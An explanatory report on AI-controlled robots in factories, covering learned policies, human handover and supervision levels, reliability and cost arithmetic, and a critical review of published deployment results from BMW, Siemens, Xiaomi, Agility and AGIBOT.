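# AI-controlled robots in factories: reliability, human supervision and the evidence needed for autonomy

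## What is physical AI in a factory, and what is handed over?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, which in a factory is a robot. A trained model computes the robot's movements from camera images and other sensor readings as it works. The robots that factories have used since the 1960s instead replay movements that an engineer worked out beforehand.

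The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, and factories added more than 600,000 that year. Until recently, most industrial robots did fixed, repetitive work in controlled settings, according to Wolf and Willige (2025) in *Physical AI is changing manufacturing*, an article for the World Economic Forum. These are programmed robots, which repeat movements that an engineer wrote or taught in advance. In robotics, a policy is whatever turns sensor readings into actions, and a learned policy is a trained model that does this in place of a program. Wolf and Willige expect factories to keep using programmed robots for high-volume, low-variety work, alongside robots that run learned policies.

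### The machines

Four kinds of robot body come up again and again in factories.

- A fixed arm stands in one place and moves a tool or gripper through several joints, like the six-axis arms that weld car bodies.
- A collaborative arm, or cobot, works closer to people, and a factory can set it up quickly and move it to another job.
- A mobile robot drives around, usually to move goods, like Amazon's Proteus, which moves heavy carts through areas where employees walk.
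- A humanoid has roughly a person's shape, like Boston Dynamics' Atlas, which its maker is developing for jobs such as putting car parts in order for assembly.

The Proteus and Atlas examples come from TechTarget's *Smarter robots*, and the description of Atlas is its maker's own. Makers also combine types of robot. One example is the "mobile manipulator", an arm on a moving base, which ISO, the international standards body, lists in a draft of its robot vocabulary.

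A robot's body does not determine how its movements are controlled. A fixed arm can run a learned policy and a humanoid can replay a program, so people can tell very little about a robot's AI from a photograph of it on a production line.

### One cycle of each

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has a station where someone takes sheet-metal parts from a rack and sets them on a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. Six-axis arms then weld the parts and feed them into the main line. Figure, the Californian company whose humanoid robot took over the loading, describes this process in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*.

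A programmed welding arm decides almost nothing during its cycle, because an engineer has already chosen the path, the speed and the welding current. In a typical cell, a few switches confirm that the parts are in the clamps and the door is shut. The arm then moves exactly as it did for the previous car. The controller compares the position of each joint with the planned one, and a person or another system inspects the weld. A program can also react a little, but only in ways an engineer has written into it. For example, a program that unscrews a nut might turn it, pull, and turn it again if the pull meets resistance.

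The best-documented factory cycle for a learned policy is a packaging job at a Siemens plant in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two collaborative arms that must take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags and put it into a cardboard box beside the product. Nothing in the bag may stick up above the product, because the box has to close flat.

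Cameras on the arms' wrists and one on the work cell record the scene. The policy computes a short run of movements from the images, then computes the next run while the arms carry out the first. One arm grips a bag at an empty corner, lifts it so that the contents slide to the bottom, and pushes it into the gap in the box. The other arm presses down whatever sticks out. Sensing, deciding, moving and checking repeat many times for each bag. If new images show a cable end still lying on the product, the policy ought to produce another push.

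The robot learned those movements from human demonstrations; no engineer programmed them. People wearing virtual-reality equipment steered the arms through the task 2,535 times on the factory floor, producing about ten hours of recordings. The team used these recordings to adjust π0.5, a model that its maker, Physical Intelligence, had already trained on other robot data.

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines a VLA as a system that needs both images and an instruction in ordinary language as inputs. The definition leaves out models that merely pick from a menu of ready-made skills, so the VLA has to produce the movement itself. Developers usually start from a model that has learned from images and text on the web, then adapt it to output robot actions. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable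 numbers that training sets), as Kadam (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, reports, and a newer group with under a billion runs on consumer graphics cards.

This does not make a VLA ready for factory use. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 broadly trained robot models, including VLAs, against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model did much of the rating and experts checked part of it, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

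### Why variation gets easier and errors get harder to list

Robots can already weld a car body to within a fraction of a millimetre because it is in the same place every time, but clearing a cluttered kitchen table, where the position of every object varies, is still a research problem. *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) makes this comparison. Candelon and Asséo are both investors, and one has commercial ties to a robot maker, but few roboticists would dispute the point.

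A programmed robot can handle only the variation its programmers anticipated. If a bag lies at a new angle, the robot needs either a rule for that angle or a vision system to measure it and a rule for using the measurement. This gets expensive in a factory with many short product runs. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls reprogramming for every new product economically infeasible in highly customised manufacturing.

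A learned policy is trained on many angles and can produce a movement for one that lies between them. The Siemens team built up this range in steps. They recorded 693 demonstrations with tidy, well-spaced bags, then 199 in which the operator first had to shift an awkward bag, then 1,401 with dense, scrambled piles. Another 242 showed how to recover from errors such as a missed grasp. The policy keeps receiving new images, so when a grasp fails, the next image shows an empty gripper, and the recovery demonstrations give the policy examples of what to do from there.

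People shake such a bag to settle its contents, but the team had to drop this step, partly because the model has no memory and cannot distinguish an unshaken bag from one shaken five times based on a single image.

The drawback of this flexibility is that engineers cannot find possible errors by reading the program. With a conventional robot program, an engineer can go through each line and ask what happens if the part is missing or sits five millimetres to the left. This produces a long but incomplete list of possible failures. The same check is not possible for a learned policy, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters and the images it may receive are practically unlimited. Good results on a standard test do not solve this problem. Kadam reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

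At Erlangen, the list of errors came from watching the robot. Over two trials, each with a bin of 30 scrambled bags, the robot left contents lying on the product in 65% of the failed attempts and took several bags at once in 23%. Incomplete insertion and poor grasps accounted for 15% each, and some attempts had more than one error. These percentages are based on a small number of failures. In some attempts, the hook on an ethernet cable had caught on the instruction manual, and the arm could not push the cable down. In others, a grasp from a poor angle caused no trouble at first but led to a failed insertion later. A team would probably not have predicted the problem with the cable hook, but once someone has seen it, the team can record demonstrations for it. The errors of a learned policy are therefore much easier to list after they happen than before.

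### Task assignment and handover

Task assignment is the factory's decision to give a production task to a robot. Managers make this decision rarely, and for a specific task at a specific station. Handover is the moment when the robot stops acting on its own and a person makes a decision, takes control or finishes the task. It can happen many times in a shift.

The loading job at Spartanburg shows how the decision rests on the moment. The robot had to set three sheet-metal parts on the fixture, each to within 5 millimetres. The station allowed 84 seconds for the whole cycle, 37 of them for loading. Figure set a target of more than 99% of cycles per shift with all three parts correctly in place, and a goal of zero interventions per shift. Those were aims, and what factories have actually measured is a separate matter. (Figure's account also leaves open how much of the robot's motion came from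 a learned policy.)

Suppose the robot drops a part. If a worker nearby sees it and seats the part by hand within the 37 seconds, the welding arms never wait. If the worker has to stop the robot, enter the cell, clear the fixture and restart everything, and this takes three minutes, the station loses about two cycles. A factory could sensibly assign the robot this task in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the robot makes the same error in both. To decide, the factory has to know, besides the robot's error rate, who or what will notice the dropped part, how far away the worker is, what the worker can do and how long it takes.

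The definition of an intervention also matters. In the broad sense, it is any human action needed to correct, restart or complete the robot's work. Figure counted the times a human "must pause or reset the robot", which, as worded, excludes a worker straightening a crooked part while the robot keeps running.

A robot is also assigned a narrow task. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) reports that the company's next humanoid was given a different job at the same plant, putting parts in sequence. Loading sheet metal well does not qualify a robot for sequencing, so the questions about handover must be answered again for the new task.

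### Between full human control and none

Engineers worked on this middle ground long before robots learned from demonstrations. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Their central idea was supervisory control, in which the machine senses, decides and acts by itself for short periods and under restricted conditions. A person plans the task, gives the machine its orders, monitors it from a distance, and occasionally steers it directly or gives it new instructions.

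A person and a computer can divide work in two ways. They share control when both act on the same task at once, for instance when a person guides the gripper and software limits its force. They trade control when one has full control of the task and then passes it to the other. For factory robots, a handover mostly means trading control.

At a loading station the steps from one end to the other might look like this:

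1. A person steers the robot's arms the whole time.
2. The robot proposes each grasp and waits for a person to approve it.
3. The robot loads parts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
4. The robot loads parts with nobody watching, and a failure detector, software that raises an alarm when failure looks likely, calls a person.
5. The robot works the whole shift with nobody on call, and people see only the finished parts and the records.

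Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale became the standard reference, but a single level cannot describe a robot that is highly automated for one part of the job and much less so for another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic.

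Under this model, the Siemens trials were only partly automated. During an attempt, the cameras, the choice of movement and the movement itself were automatic, but people judged the result and recorded what had gone wrong. The bag was moved out of the way after every attempt, whether or not it had succeeded. A film of the trials would show a robot working alone. People often overrate robots in this way, because a film captures the robot carrying out the action and misses the other functions.

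Parasuraman and colleagues also judge a level of automation first by its effect on people, then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. Automation changes what people do and can add new coordination work. A worker who used to load sheet metal now watches for rare mistakes, which is not obviously easier.

### Reliable, good and safe

A robot can have reliability, product quality or safety without the other two. Reliability means that the robot finishes its work on time and without help. Product quality means that the part meets its specification. Safety means that nobody gets hurt, though people often call a robot "safe" when they mean that it works.

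The packaging robot shows the difference between the first two. It may grip one bag, carry it over, press it down and finish within the time limit, but leave a cable end lying on the product. The motion looks complete, but the box won't close. If neither the robot nor the station detects the fault, this is a silent failure, and the fault continues down the line until a person or machine finds it.

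Safety is distinct from both. A robot that stops whenever anyone comes within two metres may never injure anyone, but it may also finish only half its cycles. Another robot could load every part correctly for a year while its arm moves at full speed through a space where a worker will one day kneel to pick up a dropped bracket. That robot could injure the worker without any malfunction, just by doing its job while the worker is there.

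Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", in a passage that the trade page *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* reprints. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single component. In this case, the system is the robot together with the fixture, the fence, the walkway and the people. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, found that two prominent schools of thought about accidents also confuse reliability with safety.

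This is why factories leave protecting people to separate safety functions, such as a protective stop, rather than relying on the learned policy. It also affects how to read a company's results. Figure's three measures at BMW were cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions, of which two concern reliability and one concerns quality. A perfect score on all three would not show that a person could safely stand next to the robot.

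## How often may a robot on a production line fail?

A success rate is easier to judge when expressed as failures per shift. If a production line allows each station 76 seconds per unit (the takt time), an eight-hour shift has room for about 379 cycles. The robot's cycle success rate is the share of those cycles that it completes correctly, in time and without an intervention. At 99%, the robot fails about 3.8 times a shift. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, the station loses nearly eight minutes per shift.

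The two minutes and the shift without breaks are assumptions, but the takt time comes from a real line. In March 2026, robots loaded nuts for three hours at the car plant of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. They succeeded 90.2% of the time at the line's fastest takt time of 76 seconds, according to Xiaomi's *2025 Annual Report*. At that pace, three hours allows about 142 cycles, of which about 14 would have failed. Xiaomi measured the success rate itself and published no count of cycles or interventions alongside it.

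Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three and Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the success rate at this station was 98% by July. That figure is for "dual-side tasks", which suggests that a cycle counts as a success only if both sides are right. If Xiaomi counted each side separately, 98% per side would mean 96% per cycle, and failures in a full shift would rise from about 7.6 to 15.

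### Running time and repair time

Engineers usually measure a machine's reliability in hours. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the total running time divided by the number of failures. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the machine works again, which here includes the wait for someone to arrive. Together they give availability, the share of the time that the machine is able to work:

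availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A robot with a 99% success rate runs for 100 cycles between failures on average, which at this station is 7,600 seconds. With repairs of 120 seconds, its availability is 7,600 / 7,720, or 98.4%. The same arithmetic for other success rates gives:

| Cycle success rate | Failures per shift | MTBF | Time lost per shift | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes | 74 minutes | 86.6% |
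| 98% | 7.6 | 63 minutes | 15 minutes | 96.9% |
| 99% | 3.8 | 2 hours 7 minutes | 8 minutes | 98.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.38 (one in 2.6 shifts) | 21 hours | 45 seconds | 99.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.038 (one in 26 shifts) | 211 hours | 5 seconds | 99.98% |

The figures for failures and lost time apply if the station attempts all 379 cycles, even if it has to run past the end of the shift. If the shift ends on time, the robot at 90.2% starts only about 328 cycles.

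Repair time matters as much as the failure rate. Suppose a robot succeeds 99% of the time, but the only person who can restart it works in another hall, so each failure stops it for 20 minutes. Its availability drops to 86%, about the same as if it failed ten times as often but each stop lasted two minutes.

The least disruptive repair is one that the robot makes by itself before the takt time runs out, because the cycle still counts as a success. If a grasp works nine times out of ten and there is time for a second try, the success rate rises to 99%, and a third try would bring it to 99.9%. These figures assume that a failed try doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* explains that the nut at Xiaomi's station has a grooved surface and sits differently in the fingers at every grasp, and that a magnet shifts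 the part slightly each time, so the tries there are partly independent. But if a reflection is hiding the nut from the camera, the second try will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, named both MTBF and single-task success rates as key indicators for the company's factory robots, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026). A factory needs both because a success rate covers only the cycles that the robot attempts. Overheated joints, lost network connections and charging also stop a station, though charging is planned and may not count as a failure. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* reports that in a later Xiaomi test, two humanoids completed a total of 8 hours and 5 minutes of work, with two charging stops of undisclosed length. If the station had stood idle for half an hour at each stop, it would have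 been working only 89% of the time, however well the robots handled the parts.

Overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) is the product of three fractions: availability, performance (actual speed as a share of planned speed) and quality (the share of units without defects). Suppose the robot at 99% takes 80 seconds per cycle instead of 76, and 99.5% of its units are good. Its OEE is 0.984 × 0.95 × 0.995, or 93%. Most of the loss comes from the slower cycle.

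Speed can outweigh everything else. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop*, puts the best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting at around 1,000 picks an hour, and specialised sorting robots at between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. By that standard a humanoid that never dropped a parcel would still score between a third and three quarters on performance. (Edwards is the technology chief of a company that sells parcel-handling systems, so he has a stake in the comparison.)

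### Ten stations in a row

If a line has ten stations in a row, each with a 99% success rate, and failures are independent, a unit has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through all ten without a fault. At 99.9% per station, that chance rises to about 99%, but on a line of 100 stations it falls back to about 90%.

Stops also add up across robots. If parts pass directly from one station to the next, a stopped station soon stops the whole line. Ten robots that each fail 3.8 times a shift cause 38 stops, so the line loses about as much time as it would with a single robot at 90.2%.

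Failures at different stations may well be related, particularly if the robots run the same learned policy. A batch of unusually shiny parts, for example, could cause several robots to fail on the same morning. On average, more units would then get through without a failure than the calculation suggests, because the failures would be concentrated in fewer units. But they would also be concentrated in time, so a factory staffed for four failures a shift might have twenty in one shift.

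Factories keep small stocks of parts, called buffers, between stations so that a stop at one station is less likely to stop the others. Two finished parts waiting after the robot keep the next station busy for 152 seconds, long enough for a two-minute repair. The station before the robot also needs two empty places to put its parts during the repair.

The robot must then work faster than the takt time to refill the buffer. If it can finish a cycle in 70 seconds, it gains six seconds each time and needs 20 cycles to make up a two-minute stop. At a 99% success rate, it averages 100 cycles before the next failure. At 90.2% it averages about ten, so the buffer runs empty and stays empty. This robot breaks even at 95%, where the six seconds gained per cycle equal the average time lost to failures. A slower robot needs a higher success rate, and one that takes the full 76 seconds can never refill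 the buffer.

### The price of a stopped line

Without a buffer, the cost of a failure depends mostly on the cost of the stopped line, and estimates of that cost vary widely. Siemens (2024) put a lost hour at $36,000 in fast-moving consumer goods and $2.3 million in the car industry, which is more than $600 a second. In an ABB survey, the figure for a typical industrial business was close to $125,000 an hour. ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* reports a later survey of 3,600 senior decision-makers, 83% of whom put the cost at $10,000 an hour or more.

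These figures should be treated with caution because both companies sell products and services meant to prevent downtime, and Siemens' *The True Costs of Downtime 2024* (2024) draws on only 181 professionals across four sectors. ReliaMag's *Industrial Downtime Cost Benchmarks* points out that the car figure applies to large car plants and should not be used more widely. It also lists lost production, idle labour, scrap, restart losses, express freight and customer penalties among the possible costs of a serious outage.

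A two-minute stop causes few of those extra costs, and the line may catch up before the end of the shift, so two minutes' worth of the hourly figure probably overstates the cost of a stop. That amount is $1,200 in consumer goods and about $77,000 in a large car plant. At $77,000 per stop, a robot with a 99% success rate would cost the car plant around $290,000 a shift. No plant would run a station like that, so either such stations have buffers or short stops cost far less than the hourly figure implies.

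### Failures that nobody notices

The failures discussed so far are ones that somebody notices. A silent failure, such as a cable end left sticking out of a box, doesn't stop the line when it happens. Because nobody notices it, the robot appears more reliable than it is.

Suppose the robot leaves a nut crooked in the floor of a car. If a sensor catches this at once, a worker straightens the nut in two minutes. If nothing catches it, other stations lay carpet over the nut and bolt a seat on top. An inspector may later find the seat loose, and somebody then spends hours taking the interior apart. If the car has already left the factory, the maker may have to recall it.

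The number of units each failure spoils also matters. A clumsy grasp spoils one unit, but if somebody knocks the camera out of alignment, every nut after that may go in slightly wrong. With one quality check an hour, the robot can produce 47 faulty units before anyone finds out. Buffers help when the robot stops, but they make this problem worse because more faulty parts accumulate between the robot and the next inspection.

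Some invented but modest prices show how much more silent failures can cost than detected ones. Suppose a worker costs $300 a shift, so the two minutes spent on each detected failure cost $1.25, and an escaped defect costs $500 to find and repair. The robot succeeds 99% of the time, one failure in ten is silent, and a buffer absorbs the stops. The 3.4 detected failures in a shift then cost about $4 in total, while the 0.38 silent ones cost about $190 on average.

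A sensor that catches half of the silent failures saves almost as much as a new policy that halves all failures. For many tasks, the sensor will be easier to get. It also makes the robot's OEE more accurate, because the quality term counts only the defects that somebody finds.

### When the robot pays for itself

A robot breaks even when the labour it saves in a shift equals everything it costs in that shift:

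L = R + N × [d × (h + t × m) + s × e]

- L is the labour saved per shift.
- R is the robot's own cost per shift, including maintenance and energy.
- N is the number of cycles per shift.
- d is the share of cycles with a detected failure, and s the share with a silent one.
- h is the cost of the worker's time for one intervention.
- t is the number of minutes the line loses per detected failure, and m the cost of one such minute.
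- e is the average cost of an escaped defect.

Edwards reports that one leading humanoid developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. A $300,000 robot used for five years of 250 working days costs $240 per shift if it works one shift a day, excluding maintenance and energy. That leaves $60 of the $300 in saved labour to cover its failures. On three shifts a day, the robot costs $80 per shift and leaves $220. The failures in the last example cost about $194 a shift, so that robot would just pay for itself on three shifts a day but lose money on one. Edwards also concludes that humanoids at today's prices need multi-shift work, but adds that a factory running several shifts could spend the same money on specialised machinery, which would produce more and pay off sooner.

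The result depends heavily on the $1.25 cost of an intervention, which is right only if the worker has other useful work nearby and loses just the two minutes. If the factory has to post someone beside the robot for the whole shift, the robot saves no labour, and it can recover its cost only if its success rate rises enough for that person to leave.

### Testing the 99.9% requirement

People in the industry often say that a production robot needs a success rate of 99.9% or better. We can test this figure by applying the formula to the robot on three shifts, with $220 a shift to spend on failures. We assume for now that there are no silent failures and no buffers. Each failure stops the line for two minutes, at one-thirtieth of the surveyed hourly cost.

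| Cost of a stopped hour | Cost of one two-minute stop | Failures the robot can afford | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $333 | two in three shifts | 99.83% |
| $36,000 | $1,200 | one in 5.5 shifts | 99.95% |
| $125,000 | $4,167 | one in 19 shifts | 99.99% |
| $2.3 million | $76,667 | one in about 350 shifts | 99.999% |

On these assumptions, a 99.9% requirement is right for a line where a stopped hour costs about $17,000. It is far too lax for an unbuffered line in a large car plant, even if a short stop really costs a tenth of the figure in the table. It is much too strict for a line with a good buffer, since the 70-second robot could keep its line supplied at any reliability above 95%.

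Human workers do not necessarily reach 99.9% either. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports a success rate of about 99% for human workers at the nut station, compared with 98% for Xiaomi's robot. Both figures come from one company and cover one station, and they may not measure the same things. If they are roughly right, requiring 99.9% would allow the robot only a tenth of the failure rate already accepted from human workers.

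There can be good reasons for that. A worker who fumbles a nut usually notices, picks up another and carries on, whereas a robot's failure may take up a second person's time. But the formula treats the worker as faultless, so it overstates the extra cost of the robot's failures. A factory should count only the failures that a worker in the same job would not have made. If a worker's errors cost the line as much as those of a robot at 99%, the robot would add no failure costs, and the decision would depend on how wages compare with the robot's price.

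A comparison with programmed robots is harder, because their success rate depends so much on the fixtures around them. Surveys of whole plants, whose machinery is mostly conventional, give a rough yardstick. Maintworld's *What Unplanned Downtime Really Costs* reports a survey of 600 respondents in Germany, Britain and the United States, in which 48% of companies had six to ten outages a week. The example station, running three shifts on five days, would stop about 57 times a week at 99% and about six times at 99.9%. The outages in the survey were probably much longer than two minutes, so the comparison is loose. Even so, at 99.9% this single station would stop nearly as often as the rest of the factory put together, which a plant manager would hardly welcome.

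The task can change the required reliability more than any of these comparisons. If a robot drops a tote, the plastic bin in which factories move parts, the drop is easy to see, the parts are usually fine, and a few spare totes at the station cover the delay. Four drops a shift would be only a nuisance. Xiaomi reports a success rate of only 90% for robots that fold returnable boxes in its logistics area, where a half-folded box probably takes someone a few seconds to fix.

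If a weld that holds a car's body together in a crash is bad, it can still look perfect from outside, and the effects may appear only in an accident years later. Suppose a robot makes one such weld on each car, and the factory builds 379 cars a day in a single shift, 250 days a year. A success rate of 99.9% then produces about 95 cars a year with a bad weld. At 99.99%, there are still nine or ten.

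For such a job, the factory has to multiply the robot's failure rate by the share of failures that inspection misses to find how often a failure goes undetected. A test that finds 99 of every 100 bad welds reduces the 95 cars to about one a year. Without the test, the robot would need a success rate of 99.999% to get the same result.

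## How well have AI-controlled robots done in real factories?

To apply these calculations to a working robot, a factory needs to know how many cycles the robot attempted, how many failed and how often people helped. Companies have published many factory results since late 2025, but rarely all three numbers for the same robot. Most published cases involve humanoids, and almost every measurement comes from the robot's maker or a factory owner working with the maker.

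### Sheet metal at Spartanburg

Figure reports that its humanoid robot, Figure 02, ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW's Spartanburg plant, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. These totals are consistent, since the robot loads three parts per cycle and so completed about 30,000 cycles. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots did the work.

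The 84-second cycle, 99% placement accuracy and zero interventions were targets, and Figure's report on the deployment contains no results for any of them. The totals allow a rough check on speed. At 84 seconds per cycle, the robots could have completed about 53,600 cycles in 1,250 hours. They completed 56% of that, or one cycle every 150 seconds on average. They may have spent some of that time waiting for the welding arms or running tests, so this doesn't prove that they were too slow, but the car count isn't evidence that they kept up either.

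Figure calls this an 11-month deployment, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of working days. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" shaped its next robot, so there were interventions, but it doesn't say how many. It does report that the forearm was the hardware that failed most often. In Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist.

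BMW's own account, Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, repeats the number of cars and describes the work as safe and precise, but it also gives no success rate. In it, the plant's head of production control and logistics calls the deployment a pilot.

Figure took the robots back when it retired its whole Figure 02 fleet in favour of Figure 03. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that BMW was dissatisfied, but it also means the robot never became a permanent part of the line. Neither company says who or what loads the sheet metal now. A different job for Figure 03, sorting parts into sequence, was announced in June 2026 (Weber, 2026, *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant*).

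BMW is trying a humanoid from another maker, Hexagon's AEON, at its Leipzig plant. It ran a first test there in December 2025 and planned a second from April 2026, followed by a pilot in the summer. According to Hexagon Robotics' *New milestone with BMW Group* (2026), AEON began production tasks on 12 June while still training for others. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Joins the Assembly Line in Europe* reports that BMW wants to study its use on battery modules and exterior parts. The public record so far contains only dates and tasks, which is too little to judge the pilot.

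### Baskets and totes

Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, has worked in customers' buildings longer than the other robots discussed here. At a car-parts plant in Cheraw, South Carolina, owned by the German supplier Schaeffler, it has loaded and unloaded an industrial washing machine since early 2025, according to Carstens in *Welcome aboard Robo*. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in the forum thread *Humanoid robots, again*, Digit picks up a 25-pound basket of bearing parts, carries it to a conveyor and returns for the next one about a minute later. It does this eight hours a day, which would come to about 480 baskets.

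Futurism's *Call The Sitter*, drawing on the same newspaper report, describes a plexiglass enclosure around Digit, which cannot yet detect people, and an Agility contractor who watches the robot. The contractor matters more to the economics than the number of baskets, because a robot with a full-time attendant saves no labour. The public accounts don't make clear whether the contractor is there only for the early months or watches several robots, and they don't include a count of interventions.

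It is also unclear how Digit covers the eight hours. Digit 4, the current model, has a run-to-charge ratio of 2:1, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, so one robot could work for only five hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Either the eight hours include charging, a second robot takes over, or the robot's working day is spread over 12 hours.

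Digit's other well-known job is at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO, where it moves totes from mobile robots to a conveyor. The pilot began in late 2023 and became a multi-year commercial contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes by November 2025. If the count started with the contract, this is about 270 totes per weekday, which a robot moving one tote a minute could finish in four and a half hours. Agility's announcement doesn't give the number of robots, their speed, their success rate or how much help they needed. A year later, MoveTheNeedle.news still gave the total as more than 100,000, so it's hard to tell how much Digit moved in 2026.

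GXO has nevertheless kept the robot. *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reported in October that Agility's first customer had returned. GXO's decision to continue is better evidence of usefulness than the tote count, because GXO pays for the robots as a service and can see every stop and intervention in its own building. It is less clear what this record shows about learned policies, because Agility describes Digit's skills as a blend of traditional control, demonstrations by remote operators and further training in simulation.

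In January 2026 the British company Humanoid reported a two-week trial of a similar task at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen. Its HMND 01, which has a humanoid upper body on wheels, took totes from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and set them down for human workers. For this trial, Humanoid (2026) lists 60 tote moves an hour, two sizes of tote, more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work, more than eight hours of uptime, and success rates above 90%. Siemens (2026) confirmed the main figures in April, but it is not an independent source because it was Humanoid's partner in the project.

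At 60 moves an hour, a 90% success rate means six failures an hour, or 48 in an eight-hour shift. That rate is also hard to reconcile with the half-hour of continuous work, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 4% chance of moving 30 totes in a row without a failure, assuming failures are independent. Either the true rate was well above 90%, or the robot failed during the half-hour and carried on, perhaps after a second try. Humanoid reports an "overall" and an "autonomous" success rate, both above 90%, without explaining the difference. The overall rate probably includes some moves that people helped with.

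### Fixed arms

The most detailed list of errors comes from a short research trial in which two fixed robot arms packed cable bags at Siemens' plant in Erlangen. Humanoids get more attention, but none of their makers has published anything as useful to an engineer who wants to know what will go wrong. The trial was too short to show how well the arms would keep up with a packing line for a month.

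AI can also reduce the number of failures that go unnoticed without controlling a robot's movements. Michigan Public's *Made in America* (2026) describes an American oven factory where robots attach glass cooktops to metal frames while AI-powered cameras look for mistakes such as a wrong gasket. When a camera finds one, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music, and staff come running.

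### Tablets at Longcheer

The strongest published success rate comes from a factory in Nanchang, China, where Longcheer Technology makes tablet computers. G2 robots from the Shanghai company AGIBOT pick tablets off a conveyor, insert them into test equipment and sort them by result. The G2 began on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March.

AGIBOT published two different success rates for its first results, from April. AGIBOT (2026) claims a rate of over 99% on its website, but the version of the announcement it distributed through the Australian news agency AAP gives over 99.9%. At about 3,000 tablets per shift, the first rate means fewer than 30 failures and the second fewer than three. Both versions also report 140 hours of cumulative operation with less than 4% lost to downtime, so the robots may have been unavailable for up to about five and a half hours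 despite their high success rate.

CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports a third figure from the same week, 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. A robot with a 99% success rate would make about 23 errors in that many tasks. At 99.9% it would average about two, and about one run in ten would have no errors. The result therefore lends some support to the 99.9% figure, if AGIBOT counted every error and did not pick its best eight hours.

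It is also unclear what counts as one task. The 2,283 tasks averaged one every 12.6 seconds, but AGIBOT says a single operation takes 19 to 20 seconds. Either one robot overlapped its operations, for example by handling two tablets at once, or the count covers more than one robot.

In June, AGIBOT tested the robots publicly in a six-day livestream from the line. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they handled more than 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99%. Early on, one robot lost its connection to the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Those two tablets are 0.012% of 17,000, enough to account for the whole gap between 99.99% and 100%.

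That makes the livestream the only result here for which an outsider can roughly reconstruct the failures. The robots' speed is harder to work out. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports eight robots working around the clock, whereas Zhang gives working hours of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. On Zhang's hours, the line handled about 260 tablets an hour. Each robot therefore handled one tablet every 112 seconds if each tablet went through only one robot, or one every 14 seconds if each went through all eight.

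To get the robots this far, a joint team found and fixed about 60 problems between December and the livestream, including misread sensors that led to collisions and commands that got lost between machines. Longcheer's head of robotics, Li Long, said in April that the project had met all its key targets, but in June he told Zhang that matching the pace of human workers at very high reliability was "the key problem we still need to solve". A customer has little reason to understate a project it has promoted, so his reservation deserves more weight than the success rate. AGIBOT was still presenting the line as a live deployment in July, so the robots evidently stayed on it after the livestream.

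### Speed and success compared with people

Xiaomi puts its robot's success rate at the nut station in July at 98%, compared with about 99% for human workers. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*, the March figure of 90.2% was for installation on both sides of the station at once, which suggests that a cycle counts as a success only if both sides are right.

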